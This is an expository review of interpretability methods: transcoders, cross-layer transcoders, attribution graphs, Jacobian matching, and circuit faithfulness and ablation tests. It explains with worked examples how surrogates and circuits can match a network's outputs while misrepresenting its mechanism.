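The analysis of width has also led to a surrogate that engineers can use with some confidence. The learning rate sets the size of each training step. Testing many rates takes much less computation on a small model than on a large one, but the small model's best rate may be wrong for a wide model. Suppose n hidden units have activations of about 1 or −1, and the output is off by an error e. One step with learning rate η changes each output weight by η × e in size, and the n changes together move the output by η × e × n. A rate of 0.01 therefore removes the error when there are 100 units, but moves the output 100 times as far as needed when there are 10,000.

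Dividing this layer's learning rate by n solves the problem. Greg Yang and Edward Hu's maximal update parametrisation, or μP, applies the same reasoning to every layer. It scales the starting weights and learning rates with width so that a training step changes each layer's activations by about the same amount in narrow and wide networks. Engineers can then tune the base learning rate on a narrow model and use it on a wide one. Hidden features also keep changing at infinite width under μP, as *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) notes, so wide networks do not become lazy.

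Transfer is easier here because both networks have a learning rate, and μP gives the exact relation between the two values. An engineer can check the result by training the wide model briefly at a few nearby rates. But the conclusion is about how to train the network, not how the trained network works. A narrow and a wide model may have the same best learning rate and still compute 36+59 with different features. The scaling argument also covers only width, so it gives no reason to expect the same rate to be best for a much longer training run or for different data.

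## Replacement layers and attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude does addition using a surrogate that keeps part of the model and replaces the rest with transcoders. A surrogate of this kind is closer to the target network than a decision tree or a set of idealised equations, because it has to reproduce the network's internal activations as well as its final answers. But a replacement layer can produce the right output through a different computation from the original layer's, and then interventions on it give wrong predictions about the network.

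### From what activations contain to what a layer computes

Each layer of a transformer has two main parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each position separately. Both add their results to the residual stream, a list of numbers for each position that later parts take as input.

Single neurons make poor variables for an explanation, so researchers first turned to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder converts the activations at one point in the network into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and rebuilds the activations from them. If the training succeeds, a person can name what many of the features stand for. But an autoencoder models only what the activations contain, so a researcher who wants to learn how a feature before an MLP affects a feature after it still has to analyze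 the MLP itself. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) explain in *DifFRACT* that each such feature is usually a combination of many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function, which makes its influence hard to trace.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, instead trained sparse layers to imitate what the MLP does to its input. In a simple version, a transcoder that receives the MLP's input x computes

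z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc),  ŷ = W_dec z + b_dec,

where z is the list of features and ŷ is the predicted output. Training reduces the squared difference between ŷ and the MLP's real output, plus a penalty for active features. Mazur and colleagues, for example, used 49,152 features to replace an MLP whose input has 3,072 numbers. Each feature reads one direction of the input and writes one direction of the output. A researcher can then calculate how strongly one feature feeds another from what the first writes and what the second reads, without going through any neurons.

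Moving from autoencoders to transcoders changed what researchers were claiming. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) admits that he underestimated this change at the time. If an autoencoder's features make the activations understandable, they legitimately describe what the activations contain, even if they are awkward for following the computation. A transcoder is also a hypothesis about how the layer computes its output from its input, and this hypothesis can be false even when the transcoder's outputs match the layer's.

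### A feature that the layer does not have

Olah's example is a layer that computes the absolute value of each number in its input. It does so with two neurons per number:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i).

An input of 0.5 activates the first neuron and an input of −0.5 activates the second, and the output is 0.5 in both cases. When Olah trained a transcoder on varied inputs, it learned almost exactly these neurons. He then repeated one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, ...), so that it made up 5% of the training data. The transcoder now developed an additional feature, which contributes

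p × ReLU(λ p·x − b)

to the output. Here p·x is the sum of the first three inputs, and λ and b are numbers set by training. The feature responds to p and writes p.

The absolute-value layer treats p like any other input and has no feature specific to it, but the sparsity penalty rewards the transcoder for adding one. To handle p the way the layer does, the transcoder needs three active features, one for each 1 in p, while the new feature produces the same output alone. Olah found that such features depend on the product of how often p appears and how strongly training rewards sparsity. A feature of this kind would be correct if the network had itself memorised p, and language models probably do memorise some of their training data.

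Suppose, for illustration, that λ = 1, b = 2, and only this feature is active near p. At p, the three inputs add up to 3, the feature has the value 1, and the first three outputs are (1, 1, 1), as in the layer. Lowering the second input to 0.9 reduces the sum to 2.9 and the feature to 0.9. The transcoder's outputs become (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), but the layer's become (1, 0.9, 1). The second input therefore affects the transcoder's first and third outputs, although it has no effect on those outputs in the layer.

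Olah expects limits on how much a transcoder's mechanism can differ from the network's, because the transcoder must reproduce the network's activations after each nonlinear step. He compares this to requiring two sorting algorithms to have the same memory contents after every step, which would probably force them to be the same algorithm. However, the example shows that a transcoder can still use a wrong mechanism within a single step.

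### Matching the response to small changes

A layer's Jacobian is a table of how fast each output changes when each input changes slightly. Near p, for the first three inputs and outputs, the layer and the transcoder have these Jacobians:

| | Layer | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| First output | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Second output | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Third output | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Olah's proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, adds the difference between the two tables to the training penalty:

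‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²,

which is the sum of the squared differences between their entries. Here six entries differ by 1, so the penalty is 6. For a ReLU layer, the Jacobian is the sum of the active neurons' output weights multiplied by their input weights. Compared over many inputs, it therefore reveals a good deal about which neurons exist and when they act together.

Calculating the full table for a large layer would take a lot of compute. Olah instead multiplies both Jacobians by a random vector v and penalises the squared length of J_MLP v − J_transcoder v, which on average gives the same result up to a constant. If each entry of v is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the squared length in the example is 12 when all three signs agree, which happens a quarter of the time, and 4 otherwise, so the average is again 6.

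In the toy problem, this penalty removed the memorised feature but left the features for the three repeated inputs slightly off. The penalty can be exploited, because a feature with large weights and a very negative bias can contribute a lot to the Jacobian while being barely active. Olah reports that a sparsity penalty closer to a count of active features greatly reduces this problem.

He also doubts that an exact match would be desirable in a real network, where neurons serve several features at once (superposition). If one active feature is spread over ten neurons, he expects the Jacobian to have one strong direction for that feature and nine weak ones for other things those neurons help to represent. A transcoder that matched the weak directions would reproduce side effects of this sharing. Leaving them out makes the surrogate easier to understand, but an intervention that moves the input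 along one of them changes the network's output, and the surrogate will miss that change.

Olah calls the note very preliminary and asks readers to treat all its claims with low confidence. The note does not measure how often transcoders for language models contain false features, but its one counterexample is enough to show that a transcoder can have a low error on its training data and still use the wrong mechanism.

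### Replacing every MLP in a model

Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs of a language model with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. The predicted output of layer ℓ is therefore a sum over all layers k up to ℓ:

ŷ_ℓ = Σ W_k→ℓ a_k,

where a_k lists the feature activations at layer k and W_k→ℓ holds the weights with which they write to layer ℓ. Training adjusts all the layers together.

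The cross-layer transcoder is designed this way because models often repeat a feature from layer to layer. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this chain to features in the first layer. On one prompt about capitals, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate ones.

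The largest cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, about 88 of them active per token, and a normalised error of about 11.5%. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, about 235 of them active per token, and a normalised error of 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues measured the 50% next-token agreement only on tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest tokens.

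Small errors can add up to this much disagreement because each layer of the surrogate passes its errors to the next, so later features receive activations unlike those they were trained on. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* reports a similar pattern for an image model. In its 2026 experiments, results stayed close to the original model's when transcoders replaced only late MLPs, but got worse when transcoders replaced the MLPs in all layers and at all positions.

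### Exact agreement on a single prompt

Because a surrogate that disagrees with the network half the time is unreliable for explaining any particular answer, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They run the original model once and record the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction, the attention patterns (which determine how much each position takes from every other), and the numbers by which the model divides its activations to keep them in a standard range. They then add the recorded differences to the surrogate as constants and hold the attention patterns and divisors at their recorded values.

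On that prompt, the local replacement model matches the original exactly, in every layer and in the final scores. It could not do otherwise. Let f be an MLP, g its transcoder and x0 the MLP's input on the prompt. The corrected replacement is

g(x) + [f(x0) − g(x0)].

When x is x0, the two g terms cancel and leave f(x0), whatever g is. A transcoder with random weights would give the same exact agreement on the prompt, and so would one with no features, which always outputs zero. This agreement is therefore no evidence that the features are right.

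Olah's example shows how little the correction helps with interventions. If the prompt's first three inputs are (1, 0.9, 1), the layer outputs (1, 0.9, 1) and the transcoder outputs (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). Adding a correction of (0.1, 0, 0.1) makes the two match exactly. If an intervention then lowers the second input to 0.8, the layer outputs (1, 0.8, 1) and the transcoder outputs (0.8, 0.8, 0.8). Matching them would now take a correction of (0.2, 0, 0.2), but the surrogate keeps the correction fixed at (0.1, 0, 0.1) and outputs (0.9, 0.8, 0.9).

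Ameisen and colleagues compare the match to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but can differ from it elsewhere.

### Attribution graphs

The local replacement model is useful because it lets researchers divide each feature's input exactly among its sources. With attention and the divisors frozen, the only nonlinear steps left are the thresholds inside the features. A feature's input before its threshold is therefore a sum of contributions from earlier features, the tokens of the prompt and the error corrections. For example, an earlier feature with an activation of 2 and a link weight of 0.5 contributes 1.

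An attribution graph displays these sums. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the errors and the possible next tokens, and its edges are the contributions. A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the answer. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes and 20% of the behaviour that the graph accounts for. They then group similar features by hand.

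For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph had two main paths to "basketball". One led from the words "plays" and "sport" to features for sports in general, and the other from the name to features for basketball. When the researchers suppressed either path in the original model, the score of "basketball" fell and the other path changed little, as expected if the two run in parallel.

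The method doesn't fully explain the model's answers to some other prompts. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", Claude continues with "Sally". The graph correctly traces this answer to the earlier "Sally". Attention picks out that word because it followed "Aunt" before, but the graph doesn't show this because the method takes attention as given. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph likewise doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer.

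The error nodes can leave just as much unexplained, because they feed into other nodes but nothing in the graph accounts for them. When a request for malware was written in scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace why Claude refused. By default, the graph also omits features that are inactive because something suppressed them. For example, familiar names suppress Claude's features for being unable to answer, and explaining a confident wrong answer may require knowing why those features were inactive.

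Features can also be narrower than the labels people give them. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. A claim about "the feature for saying 'during'" would therefore be about something the surrogate doesn't contain. Features became less general as the transcoder grew, so a larger surrogate can be more accurate but make such claims harder to state.

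### Perturbing features in the original model

Cross-layer features made it harder for Ameisen and colleagues to test their graphs in the original model. A feature's output at layer 2 may cause the layer 3 output that the transcoder also assigns to it, so adding the feature's contribution at every layer while the model runs could count the same effect twice. The researchers therefore chose a range of layers, calculated the altered MLP outputs in advance, and held the MLPs in that range to those values while letting later MLPs compute normally.

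Some predictions are almost certain to pass this test. For example, a graph might show that feature A excites B and B excites C. The researchers measure B in the original model by applying the transcoder's own reading weights to the model's activations. With attention frozen, A's contribution reaches B along fixed paths, so suppressing A lowers B by roughly the predicted amount, no matter how the MLP that B describes actually works. Ameisen and colleagues say that they get this effect "for free" and that the real test is what happens to C and to the output.

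The absolute-value layer shows why. Let A be a feature that raises the second input, B the false feature that responds to p, and C a later feature that reads the first output. Weakening A lowers the second input from 1 to 0.9. B then falls to 0.9 in the original network as well, because B is just the sum of three inputs minus 2. In the surrogate, C's input also falls to 0.9, but in the original network it stays at 1. Deleting B would not reveal the mistake either, because subtracting its contribution of (1, 1, 1) from the layer's real output leaves zeros, as does switching B off in the surrogate. To find it, a researcher has to change the layer's inputs and measure its outputs.

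In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how strongly later features responded. They compared these responses with the influence each graph assigned to each pair of features. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they are the same, was 0.72. This is good evidence that the graphs identify many of the stronger effects. But some of the pairs are presumably linked directly, and for those a fair match is nearly certain. The influence score also has no sign, so the researchers compared absolute sizes, and a feature that rose when it should have fallen would not have lowered the correlation.

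They also made matching perturbations in the local replacement model and the original model and compared the resulting changes in all the activations. One layer later, the cosine similarity between the two changes was about 0.8 and the normalised squared error about 0.4. A cosine of 0.8 means that the changes point about 37 degrees apart, which alone produces a squared error of 0.4 if they have the same size. So the surrogate gets the immediate effect roughly right. The differences grew considerably over later layers, as the predicted direction became gradually less reliable and the predicted size could be badly wrong, more so with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen divisors cause much of the error in size.

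Attention was also frozen in the original model during these perturbation experiments, so the results describe a network that cannot redirect its attention after the change. To predict what the ordinary network would do, a researcher has to let attention respond, and the effect may then be larger, smaller or different in kind.

The experimenters also had some freedom in the case studies. They usually changed several features together, tried different layer ranges and used the one with the largest effect. Setting features to zero often had too little effect, so they multiplied them by −1 or by a larger negative number. In one prompt, the model completes an acronym with "DAG". Reversing the sign of a feature that promotes A as the second letter had only a minor effect on the answer, and the researchers had to multiply the feature by −5 to see a clear one. These choices are reasonable for testing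 whether a link exists, but they give little support to a claim about how much the output would change if the feature were absent.

### Ablating pairs of features in an image generator

Mazur and colleagues applied the method to FLUX.1[schnell], which turns a text prompt into a picture by removing noise in four steps. The model processes the text and the image in two streams that exchange information through attention. The researchers trained a transcoder for each stream in each of the first 16 blocks, then built graphs that explain single features. Their local replacement model also matches the original by construction. They add that a perturbation inside it would agree with the graph by definition, because the graph was extracted from it. They therefore tested the graphs by perturbing FLUX itself.

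From each graph they took the 30 features with the most influence on the others. They removed these features one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution from the real MLP's output at that feature's position, and ran the otherwise unmodified model. Each time, they recorded how much the pre-threshold input to each of the other 29 features changed, which gives 870 ordered pairs per graph. They then correlated these changes with the graph's influence values for the same pairs.

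| Feature explained by the graph | Graphs | Mean Spearman correlation | Range | Share of its input traced to other features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image stream | 51 | 0.68 | 0.35 to 0.90 | 46% |
| Text stream | 35 | 0.55 | 0.32 to 0.73 | 84% |

The image result is close to the 0.72 for language models and is stronger in one respect, because attention could respond to the change. The 86 graphs came from the researchers' own case studies, so they are not an independent sample, as Mazur and colleagues note. They did not pick the pairs within each graph by hand. The influence score again has no sign or unit, so the correlation measures how well the graph ranks effects, not how well it predicts their size. The real effects could differ by a factor of ten or more between pairs with similar predicted influence.

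The last column is the share of the explained feature's input that the pruned graph traces to other features. Most of the rest comes from errors, from the original prompt or noise, and from links too weak to keep. Graphs for text features account for far more of this input than graphs for image features, but they rank the effects of ablations less well. The two groups differ in other ways, so the fuller graphs may not be why the rankings are worse. Still, the comparison shows that even a graph that accounts for nearly all of the input within the surrogate needs to be tested in the network.

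Mazur and colleagues also tested whether the graphs help researchers choose interventions. FLUX tends to make a stop sign red even when the prompt asks for a white one. The researchers suppressed a feature for red along with three other features, which they chose either from the graph or by how often they were active alongside the red one. Across 240 images per method, the requested colour appeared in 82.1% when the features came from the graph and in 76.7% when they were chosen by co-activation, a difference that was not statistically significant. Suppressing the features from the graph destroyed the object less often, in 13.8% of images against 21.7%. Most of the success in changing the colour therefore did not require a causal graph, although the graph seems to have helped limit the damage. These images also came from a hybrid model, in which a transcoder replaced each MLP where the researchers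 changed a feature.

### Whether cross-layer transcoders skip steps

A cross-layer transcoder gives shorter explanations partly because its causal structure differs from the network's. Ameisen and colleagues saw a possible drawback in the Copenhagen example. With a separate transcoder for each layer, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforce each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph shows none of these interactions. They write that if the model really does have them, the cross-layer version is unfaithful to it.

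*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* argues that training encourages this kind of mistake. It uses a small model that computes a Boolean function in known steps. A cross-layer transcoder could replace the chain of steps with a sum of one-step circuits that behaved identically, and widely used sparsity penalties encouraged this.

A chain of two steps is enough to see why. The first MLP of a small network reads a and writes m = ReLU(a), and the second reads m and writes o = ReLU(m). When a is 1, so are m and o. Separate transcoders need one active feature in each layer. A cross-layer transcoder can manage with a single feature that reads a and writes both m and o, and it reproduces both outputs for every value of a. In the penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use, an active feature costs

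tanh(c × the length of its combined writing weights × its activation),

where c is a constant. With c = 1 and writing weights of 1, two separate features cost 2 × tanh(1), or about 1.52. The single feature costs tanh(√2), or about 0.89, so training favours it, although it erases the step from m to o.

Setting m to 0 after the first layer exposes the error, because o then falls to 0 in the network but stays at 1 in the surrogate, where the feature writes o directly. The usual test would miss this. Suppressing the feature's contribution to the network's first layer removes m, and therefore o, which is the result the graph implies. To find the error, the researcher would have to change m alone, and nothing in the graph suggests doing that.

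Separate transcoders do not rule out the mistake. If a is still present in the residual stream at the second layer, a transcoder there could read a instead of m and fit equally well. But the penalty does not favor reading a, because the transcoder needs an active feature in the second layer either way.

The evidence from real language models is still preliminary. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that cross-layer and separate transcoders sometimes lead to sharply different explanations of the same behaviour. At least one of the explanations must then be wrong or incomplete, but the disagreement doesn't show which. When Ameisen and colleagues perturbed features in the original model, the two kinds of transcoder predicted the direction of the effects about equally well. Separate transcoders had a smaller error one layer after the perturbation, but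 in the largest surrogates their errors grew somewhat faster over several layers. These results are averages over many kinds of perturbation, so they could easily hide cases where a surrogate skips a step in the original model's computation.

A cross-layer graph can therefore support the claim that one feature affects another, but it is much weaker evidence that the effect is direct. To claim that a model gets from "Copenhagen" to its answer without first representing Denmark, a researcher would need to look for activity related to Denmark in the model itself, suppress it, and find that the answer stayed the same.

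## Circuits cut out of the network

Every node of an extracted circuit is also a node of the network, so the alignment map looks trivial. A transcoder feature, by contrast, may have no counterpart in the network. To run a circuit, researchers give the whole network a prompt, let the circuit's nodes compute as usual, and overwrite everything else with replacement values.

Conclusions can still fail to transfer, because the excluded parts of the network respond to an intervention and the replacement values don't. For example, in the toy model of self-repair by McGrath and colleagues, a circuit that outputs only x matches the network's output on every input, but it leaves out the backup that takes over when an intervention sets x to 0.

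### How researchers score a circuit

The usual score compares three runs. Let m be some measure of the behaviour, such as the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one, averaged over many prompts. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) gives the standard formula:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(network) − m(nothing)),

where "nothing" is a run in which replacement values stand in for every node. If m is 4 for the network, 0 for nothing and 3.6 for the circuit, the faithfulness is 0.9. A perfect circuit scores 1. Despite its name, this score measures output agreement and not mechanistic faithfulness, since it never looks at the steps in between.

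A second score, completeness, comes from the reverse test, in which the researcher replaces the circuit's own nodes and lets the rest of the network compute. If the circuit contains everything that matters, the behaviour should disappear, so a perfect circuit scores 0. In the toy model, the circuit that outputs x alone has a perfect faithfulness of 1. But setting x to 0 and leaving the backup free still gives the full output, so the circuit's completeness is also 1, the worst possible score. Completeness reveals the backup here because the test lets the excluded part of the network respond.

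Faithfulness also uses averages, which can hide errors that cancel. Suppose that m on two prompts is 4 and 2 for the network, 2 and 4 for the circuit, and 0 and 0 for an empty circuit. The circuit is wrong on both prompts but has a faithfulness of 1. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) therefore checks whether circuits also reproduce a model's mistakes. The best-known circuit in a language model, which names who receives something (indirect object identification, or IOI), reproduced only 14.2% of the model's errors. Adding 63 rules that restored particular attention heads at particular positions raised the figure to 75.1%, so much of what produces the wrong answers lay outside the circuit.

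### What goes in place of the excluded parts

Researchers mainly use three kinds of replacement value.

- Zero ablation sets each excluded activation to 0.
- Mean ablation sets it to its average over a collection of prompts.
- Resample ablation copies it from a run on another prompt, the donor.

The choice of ablation method can decide whether a circuit passes. Suppose an excluded unit c has the value 5 on every prompt, and a later unit in the circuit computes ReLU(s + c − 5), which equals ReLU(s) in the intact network. Mean and resample ablation both replace c with 5, so the later unit still computes ReLU(s) and the circuit passes. Zero ablation turns the later unit into ReLU(s − 5), which outputs 0 unless s exceeds 5. Unit c belongs in the circuit if the researcher wants to explain everything the computation needs, but not if the goal is only to explain how the output varies between prompts.

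Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, considers zero ablation unprincipled except for units whose default value is 0, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder. Replacing activations with their mean can be just as unnatural. He repeats Neel Nanda's example of two neurons whose activations always lie on a circle. Their mean is the centre of the circle, which no prompt produces.

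Resample ablation uses values that do occur, but they come from a different prompt and may not fit the one under test. The two prompts can also be too similar. If both end just before a name, a unit that encodes "a name comes next" has the same value in both, so replacing it changes nothing and the circuit seems to work without it. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) gives this as a reason to prefer mean ablation to patching between paired prompts. It also reports that its own circuits fail causal scrubbing, a stricter test that requires the circuit to keep working when a supposedly irrelevant node is given any value it takes on the training text.

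Optimal ablation, a more recent method, trains a constant for each excluded component. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, it brought some circuits for completing Python documentation closer to the model, but large gaps remained for IOI.

### Two subcircuits for XOR

In a very small network, one can compare every possible circuit with the original. The LessWrong series "Which Circuit is it?", by the user unruly abstractions, does this. Its second post, *How Far Can Observation Take Us?*, describes a network that computes XOR with two hidden layers of two neurons each. Each neuron applies tanh, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The training inputs included random noise so that the network would also learn to handle inputs near the four ideal ones.

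Several subcircuits gave the right answer on all four inputs. The two best, numbered 34 and 44 after the set of neurons they keep, also behaved much alike on noisy inputs and on stretched ones, such as (0, 10) in place of (0, 1), so output agreement could not separate them. In a network trained with almost no noise, the subcircuits differed more, but their ranking depended on the test. Number 44 did better than number 47 on noisy inputs but worse on stretched ones.

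*Unruly Abstractions* next overwrote single neurons inside and outside the subcircuit, using values from each neuron's normal range and values far outside it. Changing a neuron in the subcircuit should have the same effect there as in the full network. The subcircuit also implies that changing a neuron outside it should make little difference in the full network.

| Neuron changed | Values | Result |
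|---|---|---|
| Inside the subcircuit | Normal | Number 34 matched the network slightly better than number 44 |
| Inside the subcircuit | Extreme | Most subcircuits passed |
| Outside the subcircuit | Normal | Both passed easily |
| Outside the subcircuit | Extreme | Every subcircuit failed |

Only normal values inside the subcircuit separated the two, and only slightly. Extreme values inside were uninformative, probably because of saturation. Suppose a second-layer neuron computes tanh(2h + r), where h comes from a neuron in the subcircuit and r from one outside it. If h and r are both 0.5, the result is 0.91, and leaving out r lowers it to 0.76. If the experimenter sets h to 10, the result is 1.00 with or without r, so even a poor subcircuit gives the right prediction.

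Every candidate subcircuit failed when neurons outside it were set to extreme values, so none of them supports the claim that the excluded neurons don't matter under any intervention. This is a weaker objection to a claim about normal operation. A tanh neuron can't output more than 1, so the most extreme values may be impossible for any input to produce. The failure matters more to somebody who plans to amplify a feature far beyond its usual strength.

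The fourth post, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, treats the whole subcircuit as one component and everything else as its environment. It then swaps activations between a "clean" input and a "corrupted" one to answer four questions.

- Sufficiency: does the clean subcircuit restore the clean output in a corrupted run?
- Necessity: does the corrupted subcircuit destroy the clean output in a clean run?
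- Completeness: does the clean environment fail to restore the clean output in a corrupted run?
- Independence: does the clean output survive a corrupted environment in a clean run?

Several subcircuits had perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity. Number 34 alone came top in completeness and independence.

The sufficiency and independence tests both combine a clean subcircuit with corrupted surroundings. They gave different results, presumably because the part that the experimenter doesn't overwrite can still change in response to the rest. In the sufficiency test, a second-layer neuron outside the subcircuit receives clean values from the first layer and recomputes its output. In the independence test, the experimenter fixes that neuron's value, and the subcircuit responds to it.

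Number 34 therefore did best, but the tests did not determine how its neurons are connected. Several versions with the same neurons and different connections all had the same scores. The swaps also covered only the four ideal inputs. Even this much testing left a tie in a network with four hidden neurons, so a single faithfulness score is weak evidence that a circuit in a language model is the right one.

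### Self-repair in language models

In the language model that McGrath and colleagues tested in 2023, later layers made up for about 70% of the score lost to ablations in the middle of the network. A circuit that holds those later layers at replacement values can't reproduce this compensation. Suppose a middle layer contributes 10 points to the score of the right answer. Removing it from such a circuit lowers the score by 10 points (the direct effect), but removing it from the network lowers the score by about 3 (the total effect).

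The source of the compensation depends on the depth of the ablated layer. After ablations in earlier layers, most of the compensation came from other attention layers. By layer 23 of 32, nearly all of it came from the MLPs that normally lower the leading answer's score. To predict the effect of an ablation at layer 23, the circuit would therefore need to include those MLPs as well as a "backup" attention layer.

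Earlier researchers had found backup attention heads in GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) and suspected that they came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be its only cause. They conjecture that training may occasionally break a component even without dropout, and so favor networks that can work without that component.

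Self-repair also affects which circuit a researcher finds. Many searches rank components by how much the output changes when each is removed. McGrath and colleagues warn that more important components are more likely to be robust to ablation, so this ranking can put them too low. The ranking is still somewhat informative because compensation is usually incomplete.

### Two causes that are each sufficient

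Mueller connects self-repair to overdetermination, an old problem in the philosophy of causation. Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. Both rocks hit it at the same moment, and either alone would have shattered it. A test that removes one thrower at a time implies that neither of them broke the bottle, because the bottle still breaks each time.

The same can happen when two neurons feed a unit that saturates. Suppose that A1 and A2 are each 0 or 1, and that

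B = 1 / (1 + e^−z), with z = 10 × (A1 + A2) − 5.

| A1 | A2 | z | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 15 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 0.993 |
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 0.993 |
| 0 | 0 | −5 | 0.007 |

On a prompt where both neurons are active, removing either one lowers B by only 0.007. A search that removes one neuron at a time from the intact network and keeps only those whose removal changes B by more than 0.05 therefore leaves out both. The researcher would at least notice this mistake, because a circuit that lacks both neurons has a faithfulness of 0.

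Removing neurons one at a time can lead to a less obvious mistake. Suppose the search removes A1 first. B barely changes, so the search leaves A1 out. With A1 gone, removing A2 would lower B to 0.007, so the search keeps A2. The resulting circuit gives 0.993 where the network gives 1.000, for a faithfulness of 0.99. But the circuit implies that deleting A2 would switch B off, whereas in the network B would stay at 0.993. The prediction is completely wrong despite the nearly perfect faithfulness score, and even though A2 is the same neuron in the circuit and the network. If the search had started with A2, the circuit would contain only A1 and give the same wrong prediction about deleting A1.

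Mueller recommends adding activations as well as removing them. On a prompt where both neurons are inactive, B is 0.007. Setting either one to 1 raises B to 0.993, so this test finds both causes. A researcher can also remove sets of components together, but the number of possible sets grows too quickly with the number of components to try them all.

Self-repair is a slightly different case, which philosophers call preemption. Suzy's rock breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it if hers hadn't arrived first. Mueller holds that ordinary ablation finds the first cause but misses the backup until the first is removed. This is right if the backup only partly restores the output, as in McGrath and colleagues' experiments. If the backup restored it fully, a test that measured only the output would miss the first cause too.

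Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Several causes of one effect usually add up, so removing any of them makes a measurable difference. The A1 and A2 example depends on a saturating unit. It shows what a faithfulness score can miss, but not how often real circuits have this fault.

Mueller gives a real example of a related omission. In Pythia 70M, a small language model, a previously identified circuit for continuing numbered lists contained a feature for the next item in a sequence, but nothing led into that feature. The search had kept only components that noticeably changed the model's answer. Mueller repeated the search with the feature's activation as the target and found upstream features for particular numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences. Nobody could have used the original circuit to predict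 how suppressing one of these upstream features would affect the next-item feature.

### Circuits that suit the replacement signals

A search that optimises faithfulness may also favour circuits that work well with the replacement values. In October 2026, Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* They used four tasks with published circuits. Three use GPT-2 small: IOI, completing a range of years with a later year, and predicting the letters of an acronym. The fourth, completing Python documentation, uses a four-layer attention-only model. They also tested ten small transformers from InterpBench, a benchmark in which each model has a known mechanism built in.

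For each task, they made many circuits of the same size as the published one by swapping some of its parts for parts outside it. They scored each circuit first on faithfulness, measured here by how close its output probabilities were to the network's on 100 prompts, and then on how often it gave the network's answer, right or wrong, on 100 other prompts. When the answer was a year, any later year counted. Both scores used resample ablation. A pair of circuits is misranked if the more faithful one has the lower second score.

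The table gives the share of misranked pairs when both circuits are altered versions of the published one.

| Task | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the recipient (IOI) | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Later year | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Python documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

With zero ablation, faithfulness was slightly less accurate than chance on the task with years, and the circuits it wrongly ranked higher were on average 25.5 percentage points worse on the second score. On the InterpBench models, the rates with resample ablation ranged from 0.7% to 16.3%. In some cases, an altered circuit scored better than the mechanism the makers had built in.

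Geng and colleagues then repeated the comparison with circuits from four automated search methods. On the four tasks in the table, resample ablation misranked between 13.2% and 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. Across all four methods, the rate was 18.0% with resample ablation, 27.6% with mean ablation and 41.2% with zero ablation. With resample ablation, two other ways of computing faithfulness gave similar rates, so the problem isn't specific to one formula.

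The results for zero and mean ablation are good evidence that the choice of replacement can determine which circuit ranks higher. The results for resample ablation are harder to interpret, because both scores come from runs with the same kind of replacement. Some disagreement is also likely when one score compares all the probabilities and the other compares only the final answer. Most of these reversals were small, with a median loss of 1 percentage point among the altered circuits for the four tasks. Only 333 of the 2,879 misranked pairs had a loss of 5 points or more.

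The second score doesn't measure the true mechanism either, as Geng and colleagues point out, since a circuit can match the network's answers by a different mechanism. It also varies widely between published circuits. The IOI circuit gave the network's answer 99% of the time, and the Python documentation circuit only 34%. The 99% is compatible with the poor result on errors in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* if the network rarely makes mistakes on IOI prompts.

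To test whether the replacement values caused the misrankings, Geng and colleagues took 100 misranked pairs of circuits and restored some of the network's own activations, leaving the circuits themselves unchanged. They selected the same places for both circuits in a pair and restored the activations wherever a circuit excluded those places. For each pair they tried up to 50 random selections, and counted a success if one reversed the ranking on both sets of prompts. They succeeded for 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 misranked with resample ablation. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of excluded connections was enough.

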